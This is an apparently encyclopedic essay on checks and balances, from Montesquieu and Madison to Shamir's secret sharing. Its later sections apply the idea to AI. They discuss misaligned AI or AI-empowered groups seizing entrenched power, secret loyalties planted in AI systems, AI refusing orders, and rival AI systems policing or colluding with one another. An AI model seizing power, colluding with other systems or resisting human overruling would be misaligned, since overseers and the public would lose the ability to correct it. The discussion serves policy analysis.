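# Checks and Balances as a Guard Against the Worst Outcomes of Competing Powers

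## What it means for powers to check one another

Checks and balances are arrangements in which several people or bodies hold power and each can obstruct the others. For example, a constitution may let a president veto a law, a court annul one, and a legislature remove a president. Montesquieu and James Madison gave the idea its classic form in the eighteenth century. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up again because AI may give enormous power to a few people or to the AI systems themselves.

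Both settings raise the same question. If some holders of great power will want terrible things, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which holders will, can power be arranged to keep them from getting what they want without making anyone morally better?

"Baffle" is an old English verb for defeating a wish in this way. It now mostly means to puzzle, but the historical dictionary entry *Baffle* also gives the sense of frustrating someone's plans, with examples from 1675 onwards, and sailors used it for contrary winds. A crew baffled by the wind still knew where it wanted to go and still wanted to get there. According to Oxford University Press' *The level of our expertise* (2026), the verb appeared in English around the mid-sixteenth century, meaning "hoodwink, confound", and the Victorian etymologist Hensleigh Wedgwood thought it an easy step from mocking people to frustrating their efforts.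 Merriam-Webster's *baffle* still groups the word with "thwart" and "foil", and also lists a noun for a plate or wall that checks the flow of a fluid.

A check can also baffle a good plan. The dictionary quotes John Milton's complaint from 1649 that one man's "sole word and will shall baffle" what Parliament had carefully framed. The man was King Charles I, and Milton was objecting to his check on Parliament. Any power to stop terrible acts can also stop useful ones, and much of the argument over checks is about how many useful acts a society should give up.

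### Separation, checks and balance

In *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, M.J.C. Vile complained of "an extraordinary confusion in the definition and use of terms." People confuse three terms in particular. A check on an act is someone else's power to stop, delay, expose or punish it. Separation of powers means having different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge cases under it. A balance of power exists when no actor is strong enough to overpower the rest.

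A state could separate its powers without having them check one another. Jeremy Waldron's *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013) discusses what Vile called the "pure doctrine", in which each branch of government keeps to its own function and nobody belongs to two branches at once. Under this doctrine, the branches do not obstruct one another, since that would be meddling in another branch's work. The existence of several independent bodies is supposed to restrain power enough. Vile concluded that separation alone had never been an adequate basis for a stable political system, which is why it was combined with other ideas, including checks and balances. A presidential veto breaks the pure doctrine because it gives the executive a hand in making law. Duke University's *Tension by Design* (2025) describes separation as setting the bounds of each branch's power, and checks and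 balances as the places where those bounds overlap.

Checks can also exist without separation. Two chambers of a legislature do the same kind of work, yet each can block the other's bills. Waldron points out that a tribunal that is half court and half agency can be as effective a check as a proper court, so its mixed form matters only to those who value separation. He defends separation because it makes government proceed in steps, setting a general rule for everybody before making a decision about a particular person. This would be valuable even if rulers were honest. A good part of the case for separating powers therefore does not depend on frustrating bad intentions, and evidence that separation works well in a country does not show that its checks would hold.

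Balance between powers depends on their strength. A court may have the legal right to annul a general's decree, but if the general commands the only army in the country, the court cannot force him to comply. Two armed neighbours may deter each other for decades even with no law governing them both.

Most of these devices aim to prevent concentration of power, in which a very small group can decide for everyone else and nobody can remove it. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a related term, the singleton, as a single decision-making authority at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. A world dictatorship would be one, but Bostrom also counts a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine if it were powerful enough. So a singleton need not be a concentration of power as defined here, since the citizens of a world republic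 might still vote their leaders out. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, which has several powerful actors, none of them dominant.

### Joint control, dispersal and mutual policing

Dividing a power among ten people can mean quite different things, depending on whether each of the ten can use it alone.

Under joint control, a dangerous act needs the consent or help of several holders of power. For example, if a company's cheques need two signatures, a dishonest treasurer cannot empty the account unless another signatory is dishonest or careless.

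Under dispersal, many people hold the same power and each can use it alone. Millions of people own matches, for example, and none needs a neighbour's permission to strike one. This protects people by preventing anyone from monopolising fire, but it also lets a single arsonist start one.

When the holders of dispersed power also police one another, each can still act alone, but the others can detect, resist or punish what it does. Similarly, neighbours who watch one another's houses cannot stop a man from starting a fire, but they may smell the smoke, fetch water and later testify against him.

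In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir uses company cheques to show how the number of people who must cooperate in an act affects both security and convenience. Giving every executive a copy of the firm's digital signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all the executives to take part every time is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

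Suppose *n* people share a power and any *k* of them can use it together. Preventing its use then takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. When *k* = 1, the arrangement is dispersal, and every holder must refrain to prevent the power's use. When *k* = *n*, one refusal is enough. With eleven holders and a threshold of six, any six can use the power or block its use.

Shamir built the threshold into the key itself, so that enforcing it does not depend on a bank clerk remembering to count signatures. For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the line. A single point is compatible with every possible height, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. The scheme enforces joint control even against people who would ignore a rule,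 but it does not stop two people who agree to cheat together.

Shamir also noted that joint control can paralyse a group if every member has a veto. This is tolerable when the group is guarding against a dangerous act, such as launching a weapon. But when doing nothing is the danger, as in an invasion or an epidemic, one bad member can cause the catastrophe by vetoing a response.

Dispersal has a different weakness, which is that the chance of a harmful act grows with the number of people who hold power, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem for groups of altruists in which each member can launch an initiative alone. The member who acts tends to be the one who has overestimated the benefits. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one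 who has overestimated the prize.

Mutual policing works only if the other powers notice an offence in time and survive to respond. Powers that can contain a small, slow harm may be unable to contain a large, sudden one. Mutual policing also requires that the would-be offender care about punishment, and a fanatic may not.

Two kinds of failure can undo any of these arrangements. In collusion, parties who were meant to check each other cooperate against those the check protects, as when the two signatories split the money. In correlated failure, several checks fail together because they share a cause, such as the same training, owner or political party. Two honest signatories may both approve a forged invoice because they learned to spot forgeries from the same faulty manual. The firm's two checks then amount to one against that fraud. Unlike collusion, correlated failure requires no understanding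 between the parties, so a search for secret dealings will not find it.

### Designing for the worst office-holders

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) thought that political theory since Plato had focused on the wrong question. Plato asked who should rule, and answered that the best should. Popper wanted to ask instead how to keep a bad ruler from causing too much harm. Belangia's *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'* quotes another passage in which Popper called this the problem of checks and balances and treated it as the fundamental problem of political theory.

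Popper's question leads to worst-case design, which means choosing institutions by how much harm they allow under the worst office-holders rather than how well they do under good ones. An invented example shows what society gives up for this protection. Under arrangement A, a few people hold great power and face few obstacles. There is a 95% chance that they are decent and the result is worth 100 to society, and a 5% chance that they are dreadful and the result is worth −1000. Under arrangement B, others can obstruct whoever holds power, so the result is worth only 40 under decent holders but falls only to −100 under dreadful ones.

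A has the better average, at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45, against 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33 for B. The checks in B lower the result by 12 points on average, and by 60 points whenever the holders of power are decent, which is nearly always. In exchange, the worst result is one tenth as bad. B works like insurance, so it looks wasteful in an ordinary year.

However, the ranking is sensitive to the 5% figure. If the chance of dreadful holders is *p*, the average is 100 − 1100*p* under A and 40 − 140*p* under B. The two are equal when *p* = 60/960, or 6.25%.

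| Chance of dreadful holders | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 37.2 |
| 5% | 45 | 33 |
| 6.25% | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 10% | −10 | 26 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of getting a tyrant to within a percentage point or two, so someone who looks only at averages would often not know which arrangement to prefer. Repeated draws also add to the risk. If a society under A draws new rulers repeatedly, independently and at the same odds, it is more likely than not to have met the −1000 outcome by the fourteenth draw. An average is a sensible guide only for someone who can absorb a loss and continue.

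None of this requires relying on the worst case alone, as the decision rule called maximin does. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It favours B at any odds, even if dreadful rulers turned up once in a billion draws and choosing B meant giving up 60 points in almost all the others. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, describes it as an extremely pessimistic standard and adds that John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with it, did not think it was a suitable general guide. Worst-case design is easier to defend when limited to cases where the chance of disaster is more than negligible and the disaster would be irreversible.

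The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, argued that constitutional rules should be chosen on the assumption that people are self-interested. One of their reasons was that economists already assume self-interest in markets, so anyone who assumes something nicer about politics must justify the difference. But a self-interested official is well short of the worst case, because he will respond to a salary, a threat of prison or the prospect of losing office. A ruler who wants to destroy a people, and would accept his own ruin to do it, will not. Checks that work by making abuse unprofitable may fail against such a ruler, whereas a check that leaves him unable to act alone would still stop him.

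The example also assumes that the checks in B hold the damage to −100. A constitution with B's delays but no power to stop a tyrant would give society 40 in good times and −1000 in bad ones. Whether dividing power produces B or this worse constitution is an empirical question that the example cannot settle.

The catastrophes that matter most in designing checks and balances are mass death and the permanent loss of the ability to correct those in power. Popper's theory helps explain why the second belongs beside the first, even if nobody dies initially. He valued the vote because it lets people dismiss a government without bloodshed, not because he thought majorities were usually right. People who can still dismiss their government this way can recover from many mistakes.

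Popper opposed proportional representation because it tends to multiply parties. With many parties, he argued, coalitions become unavoidable, and voters cannot tell whom to blame or be sure of voting anyone out. His view of coalitions is open to doubt, but his objection shows how one way of dividing power can weaken an existing check.

### Two dangers from AI

People could use AI that obeys them to seize power over everyone else. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could also take power itself.

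In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hobbs deal with the danger from people. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". It could begin gradually, with one company or country building up a lead in AI, or almost instantly, if someone hacks the AI systems that others depend on or gives those systems a secret loyalty. On this definition, a very rich company or even a brutal government falls short of the extreme case as long as others can still undo what it has done.

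The two dangers call for different checks, which can conflict. AI systems can help stop a would-be dictator by refusing certain orders, as soldiers sometimes have. A misaligned system is less dangerous if humans can overrule it and switch it off, but an AI that decides for itself which orders to refuse is harder to overrule. Both dangers can also arise at once, when someone seizes power with an AI system he wrongly believes to be loyal.

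People disagree about what checks and balances can do about AI. Some argue that many AI systems, controlled by different people or groups, could hold one another to account, much as rival institutions do. Others argue that AI will remove the existing checks, which depend on the powerful needing other people's cooperation, because it will end that need. Still others argue that very few people, or none, should have the most dangerous AI, since each additional holder adds to the chance of disaster.

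## Why constitution writers divided power

Ancient writers hoped to restrain power by giving each social class a share of it. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits Aristotle with establishing the idea that a government combining rule by one person, the few and the many might be the most lawful and moderate. Such a government might also bring the wealthy and the common people, who fought each other in most Greek cities, into the same politics.

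Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, argued in his *Histories* that every simple form of government decays: kingship into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. He thought Rome had held off this decay by mixing the three, so that its consuls, Senate and people could each hinder the others. A consul on campaign commanded like a king, but the Senate controlled his army's grain and pay, and he had to answer to the people when he left office.

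Mixed government needs a society with distinct classes, such as the Crown, Lords and Commons in England. The Americans who wrote a constitution in 1787 had no king or hereditary nobility to balance. *The Rise and Fall of the "Doctrine" of Separation of Powers* (Kurland, 1986) quotes at length the historian Gordon Wood, who argued that they kept the old forms of mixed government but removed the social classes from them. Offices would check other offices, and all of them would derive their power from the same people. A senator had no ready-made reason to resist a president, as a lord had to resist a king, so the designers had to supply one.

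Montesquieu had given constitution writers part of the case for dividing power. He argued in book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people with power tend to abuse it, so power must be arranged to check power. Story (1833), in *Distribution of Powers*, a chapter of his commentaries on the American Constitution, quotes Montesquieu's reasons for separating legislative, executive and judicial power. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. If judges could also make law, they would have arbitrary control over people's lives, and if they also commanded the government's force, they could act as oppressors. The English jurist William Blackstone added that a legislature that does not control the executive will be careful not to give it enough power to threaten the legislature.

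David Hume wrote that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, takes this to mean that constitutions work best when their writers presume all officials are knaves, whether or not Hume believed they were. Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even a nation of devils could set up a workable state if they were intelligent. Good institutions would set their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behaved as if they had no bad intentions.

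Hume's knaves and Kant's devils both calculate their own interests, but a fanatical ruler may not. If he needs the consent of a legislature and a court, they can still restrain him as long as the legislators and judges are ordinarily self-interested and would lose if he succeeded. This protection fails when fanatics hold all the offices whose consent they need.

### Will, means and motive

James Madison developed the argument in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the name Publius to win support for the new Constitution. In No. 48 he argued that written limits on each branch's power, which he called "parchment barriers," would not be enough.

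One reason for dividing power is that nobody can define its limits precisely. Kurland notes that Madison conceded in Federalist No. 37 that political science had not defined legislative, executive and judicial power with enough certainty. An official who oversteps can therefore usually claim that he has not. Story added that interest and party feeling bias how people read the rules, and that the public had often approved of usurpations. There were examples in the American states. Jefferson complained that all the powers of government in Virginia ended up with the legislature, and an official review in Pennsylvania found many breaches of the state's constitution.

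Hamilton had used the parchment argument even earlier, against a ban on peacetime armies. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed troops to deal with insurrections, and he concluded that any written ban would be broken when the same need arose. Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that a rule is futile if the people it restrains have an incentive to break it and nobody else has an incentive to enforce it. A constitution has no enforcer outside society, so people within society must have their own incentives to enforce it.

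In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wrote that each branch must have a will of its own, the constitutional means to resist the others, and members with a personal motive to use those means.

A branch can act independently if the others have little say over who its members are and what they are paid. Strictly applied, this principle would require the people to choose judges as well as the president and the legislature. Madison made an exception for judges because they need unusual qualifications, and because permanent tenure soon ends any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. By this reasoning, an official's independence depends more on who can remove him than on how he was appointed.

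Madison thought that the strength of a defence must match the danger of attack. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with different kinds of election, and to strengthen the executive. The Swiss writer Jean-Louis de Lolme, whom Story quotes, had argued that the executive should have a single head and the legislature should be divided. An executive has to subvert the laws step by step and is easier to watch when one person heads it, while a legislature can change the laws in a moment.

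Officials also need a motive to check one another. Madison's answer was that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to be important will want the Senate to be important, so he will resist a president who tries to bypass it, even if he doesn't care about liberty.

Resistance can fail if those who should resist lack power, motive or independence. An official who can veto a measure, and wants to, may still sign it if the president can dismiss him. Congress may have the power to remove a president but leave it unused because its members benefit from his success. A court may be independent and determined, yet find that nobody carries out its orders. Hamilton admitted in Federalist No. 78 that the courts have "neither Force nor Will" and depend on the executive to enforce their judgments.

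Ambition is a limited safeguard against the worst abuses because an ambitious official defends his own office, and defends the public only where its interests coincide with his. If a president plans to take over Congress's powers, members of Congress have a selfish reason to stop him. But if he plans to persecute a small and unpopular group, he may be taking nothing from other officials, in which case none of them has a selfish reason to object.

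### Why the powers overlap

A branch can resist another only if it has some share in the other's work. For example, a president who had no part in legislation could not veto a bill. Opponents of the Constitution thought such overlaps violated Montesquieu's principle of the separation of powers.

Madison replied in Federalist No. 47 (reprinted in a University of Louisville collection of the ratification debates). He agreed that putting all powers in the same hands is the very definition of tyranny, even when the people elect those who hold them. But Montesquieu had taken his model from Britain, where the king could reject laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords was also the highest court. Madison inferred that Montesquieu objected only when whoever held all of one power also held all of another.

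According to Story, Blackstone went further and argued that complete separation would eventually cause the union of powers it was meant to prevent, because a legislature whose bills nobody could refuse would gradually take over the executive's rights. Blackstone therefore wanted the king to have a share in legislation, but only the power to reject laws, not to make them. He likened this power to that of the Roman tribunes, who, as Cicero remarked, could prevent wrong but not do it.

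Most of the powers a constitution gives one branch over another's work are powers to refuse. A bad president can use a veto to block good laws but not to enact bad ones, so the worst he can do with it is leave the existing law in place. That is tolerable only if the existing law is tolerable. Madison still had doubts about an absolute veto. He feared that a president would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The US Constitution lets two thirds of each chamber of Congress override a veto.

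### A president who wants to jail his opponents

Suppose an American president wants to imprison opposition politicians and newspaper editors for criticising him, and no law makes such criticism a crime. If he follows legal procedure, he needs the cooperation of several bodies he does not control.

| Body | What he needs from it | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | A bill making the criticism a crime | There is no new crime |
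| Senate | The same bill | There is no new crime |
| Grand jury | An indictment | The felony case cannot go to trial |
| Trial judge | A ruling that the law is valid | The judge dismisses the charge |
| Trial jury | A unanimous guilty verdict | There is no conviction |
| Appeal courts | A ruling that upholds the conviction | The prisoner goes free or gets a new trial |

Representatives, judges and jurors share control with the president, since a refusal at any stage stops or at least delays him. They have different motives for refusing. A representative may vote against a law because he worries that the next president will use it against him. A federal judge keeps his post and salary whatever the president thinks of his ruling. Jurors have no political career to protect and go home when the trial ends.

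The president might instead ignore the law and send soldiers to make the arrests. A judge can order the prisoners' release but has no troops, so it now matters whether the soldiers and jailers refuse to obey the president. If they obey him, Congress can stop paying them. Story thought this control of money could "unnerve the power of the sword". The House can also impeach the president, and two thirds of the senators present can remove him. But these remedies take time, and a president who has already jailed enough members of Congress may prevent the vote. This defence also assumes that he needs many people to carry out his orders, and some writers on AI doubt that future rulers will need them.

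Checks that consist of powers to refuse favour whatever is already in place, so they work much better against a new tyrannical power than against one that a careless legislature has already granted. Suppose that Congress, during some past war, let presidents detain anyone they judged dangerous, and never repealed the law. A majority in either chamber could have stopped the law before it passed. Now its opponents must repeal it over the president's veto, which takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. The president can therefore keep the law with 146 loyal representatives or 34 loyal senators. The courts may still strike it down, but in Congress the obstacles to passing legislation now protect his power.

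Elections are supposed to let voters remove bad rulers, a power Popper prized. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and the other checks "auxiliary precautions". But a president who jails his rivals attacks the primary control by leaving voters nobody else to elect. The auxiliary checks must then restrain him at least until the opposition can contest an election.

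### Tyrannical majorities and the federal system

Elections don't protect a minority that most voters want to persecute. The president and Congress answer to those voters and, over time, choose the judges. Madison took this danger as seriously as the danger from rulers.

Madison considered giving power to someone independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king, but rejected the idea because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against everybody. He relied instead on the size and variety of the country to protect people whom no official has a selfish reason to defend. In a large republic with many interests and religious sects, a majority has to be a coalition, and he thought such a coalition would seldom agree on anything except justice and the general good. The National Constitution Center's *James Madison and the Judicial Power* describes this idea, from *The Federalist*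 No. 10, as his best solution to the power of popular majorities in the legislature, ahead of any adjustment to the branches of government.

Federalism adds what Madison called a "double security". The people divide power between the national government and the states, and each then divides its share among separate branches. In the example, state governors have their own police and jails, and can refuse to lend them to the president. This makes mass arrests harder, but it does not release anyone held in a federal prison.

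A single faction can more easily dominate a state than the nation, because a state is smaller. Madison predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, majorities would oppress people so often that the factions responsible would soon call for some outside power. On this view, the states help restrain a tyrannical national government, while the nation's size and variety help restrain a tyrannical majority. Neither safeguard works automatically. For generations, southern states used their independence to protect slavery and then racial segregation.

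Some contemporaries thought the scheme was too clever. An opponent of the Constitution writing as Centinel, whose work is in the University of Louisville collection, feared that the Senate and the president would collude to form a new aristocracy. He preferred a simpler government because voters could tell whom to blame, and he trusted a virtuous public more than politicians' private ambitions. Madison's system does make blame harder to assign, but Centinel's alternative depends on the public remaining virtuous and offers a minority little protection if the public does not.

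### When party matters more than office

Kurland observes that even the best-informed founders did not foresee national political parties. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, June 2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes based a general objection to Madison on these parties. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes the view they challenge as orthodoxy that even schoolchildren can recite. They claim that competition between parties, rather than between branches, is the central dynamic of government, according to a summary of a lecture by Pildes in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

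The objection applies to the motive Madison relied on, but not to the will or the means. A senator from the president's party may gain more from the president's success than from the Senate's importance, and he may lose his party's support at the next election if he defends the Senate. When the other party holds Congress, the president will meet plenty of resistance, but The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) points out that this is one party checking another. Madison expected members of Congress to protect its powers whoever was president. If they do so only when the other party holds the White House, the essay argues, that is a sign that the separation of powers has broken down.

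Several checks can protect much less when they tend to fail together, which is called correlated failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the House, the Senate and the Supreme Court each have a 30% chance of refusing to go along with the president's plan to jail his critics. If they decide independently, the chance that all three consent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If one party controls all three and they act as a bloc, that chance rises to 70%, the same as with only one check.

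Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who stress conflict between parties underestimate the constitutional importance of conflict within them. A governing party may contain regional factions, rivals for the presidency, and members from districts where the president is unpopular. If the president's party has 220 seats in the House and the opposition has 215, just three defectors can defeat a bill by voting with the opposition.

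This reply works better for some checks than for others. Three defectors can stop a new law, but they cannot repeal an old one over a veto, and removing a president takes two thirds of the Senate. Party loyalty therefore most weakens the checks that need large majorities, including most of the remedies for a president who has already acted. It has less effect on courts with judges from earlier administrations and on states the other party controls. Washington Monthly's *Madison’s Constitution is Coming Undone* (2025) claimed that Donald Trump and Elon Musk were testing Madison's logic as never before. It appeared in February, a month into Trump's second term, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding that the checks had failed.

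One response to party loyalty is to give the opposition party more means of resistance, since it already has the motive. The Senate filibuster does this by letting 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. But Madison thought minority factions were a minor danger because the majority could outvote them, and Vermeule points out that the filibuster disables that safeguard. He adds that blocking government can be as oppressive as taking it over.

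### The risks that precautions create

Brennan and Buchanan argued for assuming self-interest when writing rules, partly for consistency with economics. Vermeule draws another argument from their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985), that a bad official may do much more harm than a good one does good. If a good official adds 10 units of benefit and a bad one destroys 90, one bad official in ten cancels out the work of the other nine. Designers who can estimate the share of bad officials may give the harm extra weight, while those who have no idea may plan as though every official will be bad, which is a form of maximin.

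Vermeule argues in *The Constitution of Risk* that constitution writers should aim for the optimal level of official abuse rather than the lowest possible level, because a government strong enough to be useful will sometimes abuse its strength. At the opposite extreme, Brutus, a pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, held that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that could injure them. A state that followed this rule could hardly have an army or collect taxes.

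Vermeule distinguishes precautions that endanger something else from precautions that worsen the danger they address. Hamilton warned about both kinds when discussing standing armies. He argued that a ban on peacetime armies would invite foreign invasion. He also argued that if fear of a national army led Americans to reject the Constitution, the separate states would arm against one another and strengthen their executives until they drifted towards monarchy.

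Checks on presidents might backfire in a similar way. If they block reform during a crisis, the public may accept a dictator who promises to remove them. Vermeule cites studies of Latin America in support, but admits that the evidence is contested, since countries that were already unstable may have been more likely to choose presidential government. He also criticises the law professor Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority in Congress each time a president's emergency powers are renewed. He argues that legislators who know the next vote will be harder to win may grant the powers more casually the first time.

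A constitution designed on the assumption that officials are dishonest may make dishonest officials more common. Heavy monitoring can lead officials to think their colleagues are cheating, and honest people may not want a job in which everyone treats them as suspects.

Defenders of precaution reply that officials who weigh each case on its merits may be too optimistic about disasters, or too responsive to private lobbies, and that a fixed rule can compensate. Vermeule answers that biases run in both directions, and that judges can be so afraid of panic that they forbid measures an emergency justifies. Jonathan Turley's review, *A Fox in the Hedges*, is sceptical of his approach and observes that Vermeule keeps returning to the chance that limits on presidents will provoke abuses, though he calls that chance remote. This looks like the same preoccupation with unlikely disasters that he criticises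 in others. But Vermeule uses the example to show that worst-case reasoning can be used against any arrangement, including one with many checks.

Vermeule's argument refutes the rule that more checks are always safer. It is a weaker objection to designing a constitution around worst cases if those are limited to irreversible disasters. A legislature that fails to pass a useful reform can usually try again next year, but an opposition whose leaders are all in prison may never win another election. Vermeule accepts that weighing risks even-handedly may favour particular precautions.

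Some designs reduce both the risk of abuse and the risk of inaction. Vermeule quotes Story's advice to check the undue exercise of the power to raise armies rather than withhold it. The Constitution lets Congress raise an army but limits each grant of money for it to two years. The country can defend itself, but a president who turns the army on his opponents will lose its funding unless both chambers vote to continue it. In the detention example, an expiry date would have let a bare majority in either chamber end the president's power by refusing to renew it, instead of requiring two thirds of both. Vermeule's objection to Ackerman still has some force, because legislators may be more willing to grant a power they expect to lapse. One reckless chamber could also leave the army without pay during a war.

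## The case for many AI systems that hold one another to account

Madison set ambitious officials against one another because he did not want liberty to depend on their virtue. Several writers want to do much the same with AI systems and the people who control them. They think the world would be safer with many powerful systems, serving different people and purposes, than with one system that its builders have tried to make perfectly good.

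The case for having many AI systems hold one another to account rests on four claims. Nobody can be sure that a particular builder or AI system deserves power over everyone else. Rivals have reasons to expose one another's faults. One system can correct errors that another cannot detect in itself. If a single controller goes wrong, nobody else has the power to correct it.

J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, made an early version of this case in a post for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. He traced the idea to *Mind Children*, a book Hans Moravec had published nearly twenty years earlier, and quoted at length from David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer.

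### Why one good controller is not enough

Brin starts from the claim that everyone, including leaders, is deluded about something. He believes that criticism from other people has helped correct these delusions, and that no method a mind applies to itself is enough, including the many that sages have recommended. He calls this mutual criticism "reciprocal accountability" and finds it in markets, science, courts and democracy. He expects AI systems to have the same flaw, so he would be most reassured to see "a great diversity of mega minds" competing under civil rules and keeping one another honest.

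In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (about 2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann turned this outlook into a safety strategy. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass humans soon after it matches them. Popper criticized Plato for trying to find a perfect dictator, and they apply the same criticism to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in their view are trying to build one. The designers of such an AI would have to settle what humans really want, a question philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, before someone builds the technology. The three would rather "depessimize", or design against the worst case, as they think the American founders did when they wrote a constitution to guard against tyranny.

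In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to even a perfectly kind AI looking after people as a parent looks after children, because he considers such a parent close to a benevolent dictator. He argues that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including governments, companies and the AI itself. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. But he points out that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, and he thinks the response to them was not worth the freedoms Americans gave up.

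Ramez Naam, a technologist whose family left Egypt's dictatorship when he was three, relies more on the historical record. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people build one supreme AI, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He argues that over-concentration of power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

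Naam's rule is reasonable for mistakes people can undo, but it is harder to accept for a disaster nobody would survive, since the proof might arrive too late to use. He also observes that the vast majority of past technologies improved life on the whole, but none of them could have taken control from the people who made them. His two worlds also leave out the arrangement most like the present, in which a handful of companies compete and none of them rules.

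Supporters of plural AI also overstate the fourth step if they apply it to every singleton, since Bostrom's term includes a democratic world republic. The step holds only for a controller that its subjects can neither remove nor resist. So a defender of a single AI project could answer that the project needs good internal checks, not external rivals.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has described how an internal check can go wrong. OpenAI's board had the power to restrain the company, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In a passage reprinted by Fortune (2023), Buterin called the structure well-intentioned but said the episode made it look like "an abject failure". He objected that five people who answered to nobody had made key decisions based on secret information, and had refused to explain themselves until employees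 threatened to quit en masse. In his view, a board meant to guard against concentrated power was itself an example of it. A rival company acting as a check would at least not have depended on OpenAI's employees for its survival. Still, this is one case, and someone could equally conclude that OpenAI needed a better board.

A single controller also creates dangers before it takes power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, warns that people inside an organisation with supreme power would compete fiercely to run it, and that ruthless people would tend to win. It adds that other nuclear-armed states might attack first if they thought the organisation was about to take over. The post also lists dangers of a world with several powers, including AI-assisted weapons in many hands, and claims only that such worlds deserve more study than they get.

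### Why rivals would correct one another

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin proposes that people reward AI systems for exposing bad behaviour by other AI systems, perhaps with more memory or processing power. Human societies restrain the powerful by setting rival lawyers and companies against each other. Soon, he argues, only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems that cheat or lie. People would not have to define every offence in advance, and the watchers would improve along with the systems they watch.

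Someone must still decide whether an accusation is true, and Brin declines to say how the courts would work. Humans could judge some cases, because evidence is often easier to check than to find. An auditor may need months to find a forged invoice, but anyone can then check it by calling the supplier. Without evidence they can check, people would have to decide which AI to believe, and the AI systems might collude. The rewards also conflict with Brin's wish for rivals of roughly equal strength, because an AI that won them repeatedly would pull ahead.

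The writer Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join human society, since the feelings that make people respond to such invitations evolved over millions of years. Hall agreed but thought this made little difference. In his Foresight Institute post, he replied that he was relying on the advantages of belonging to civilisation, which would be so great that joining was the only rational choice. This is Kant's argument about the nation of devils. It works for an AI that gains more from trade than it could take by force, but an AI that could overpower everyone else would have another rational choice. Hall's answer therefore assumes that no system is that strong.

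Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines, companies and states, and that its institutions have so far kept these powers mostly cooperating. In their view, new AI systems could join on the same terms, provided that different parties deployed them at the same time for different ends and none could dominate. However, companies and states consist of people who can refuse orders, so their record may be a poor guide to AI systems that don't need people.

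The authors also agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff, in which one AI reaches AGI first and takes control, is more likely than a gradual one. They reply that if people can control such a system well enough to give it a good goal, they can use that control to distribute the technology instead. But a single company might have that control, and it would have to give up its lead voluntarily. The authors show that distribution may be possible, but they don't explain why the company would choose it.

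Peterson and colleagues also worry that once machines do all work better than people, anyone without capital will have nothing to bargain with. They therefore take up the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would release most of each share gradually, as they do for children who inherit. The shares would be worth something only if AI systems respected human property, so the plan depends on the checks it is supposed to support.

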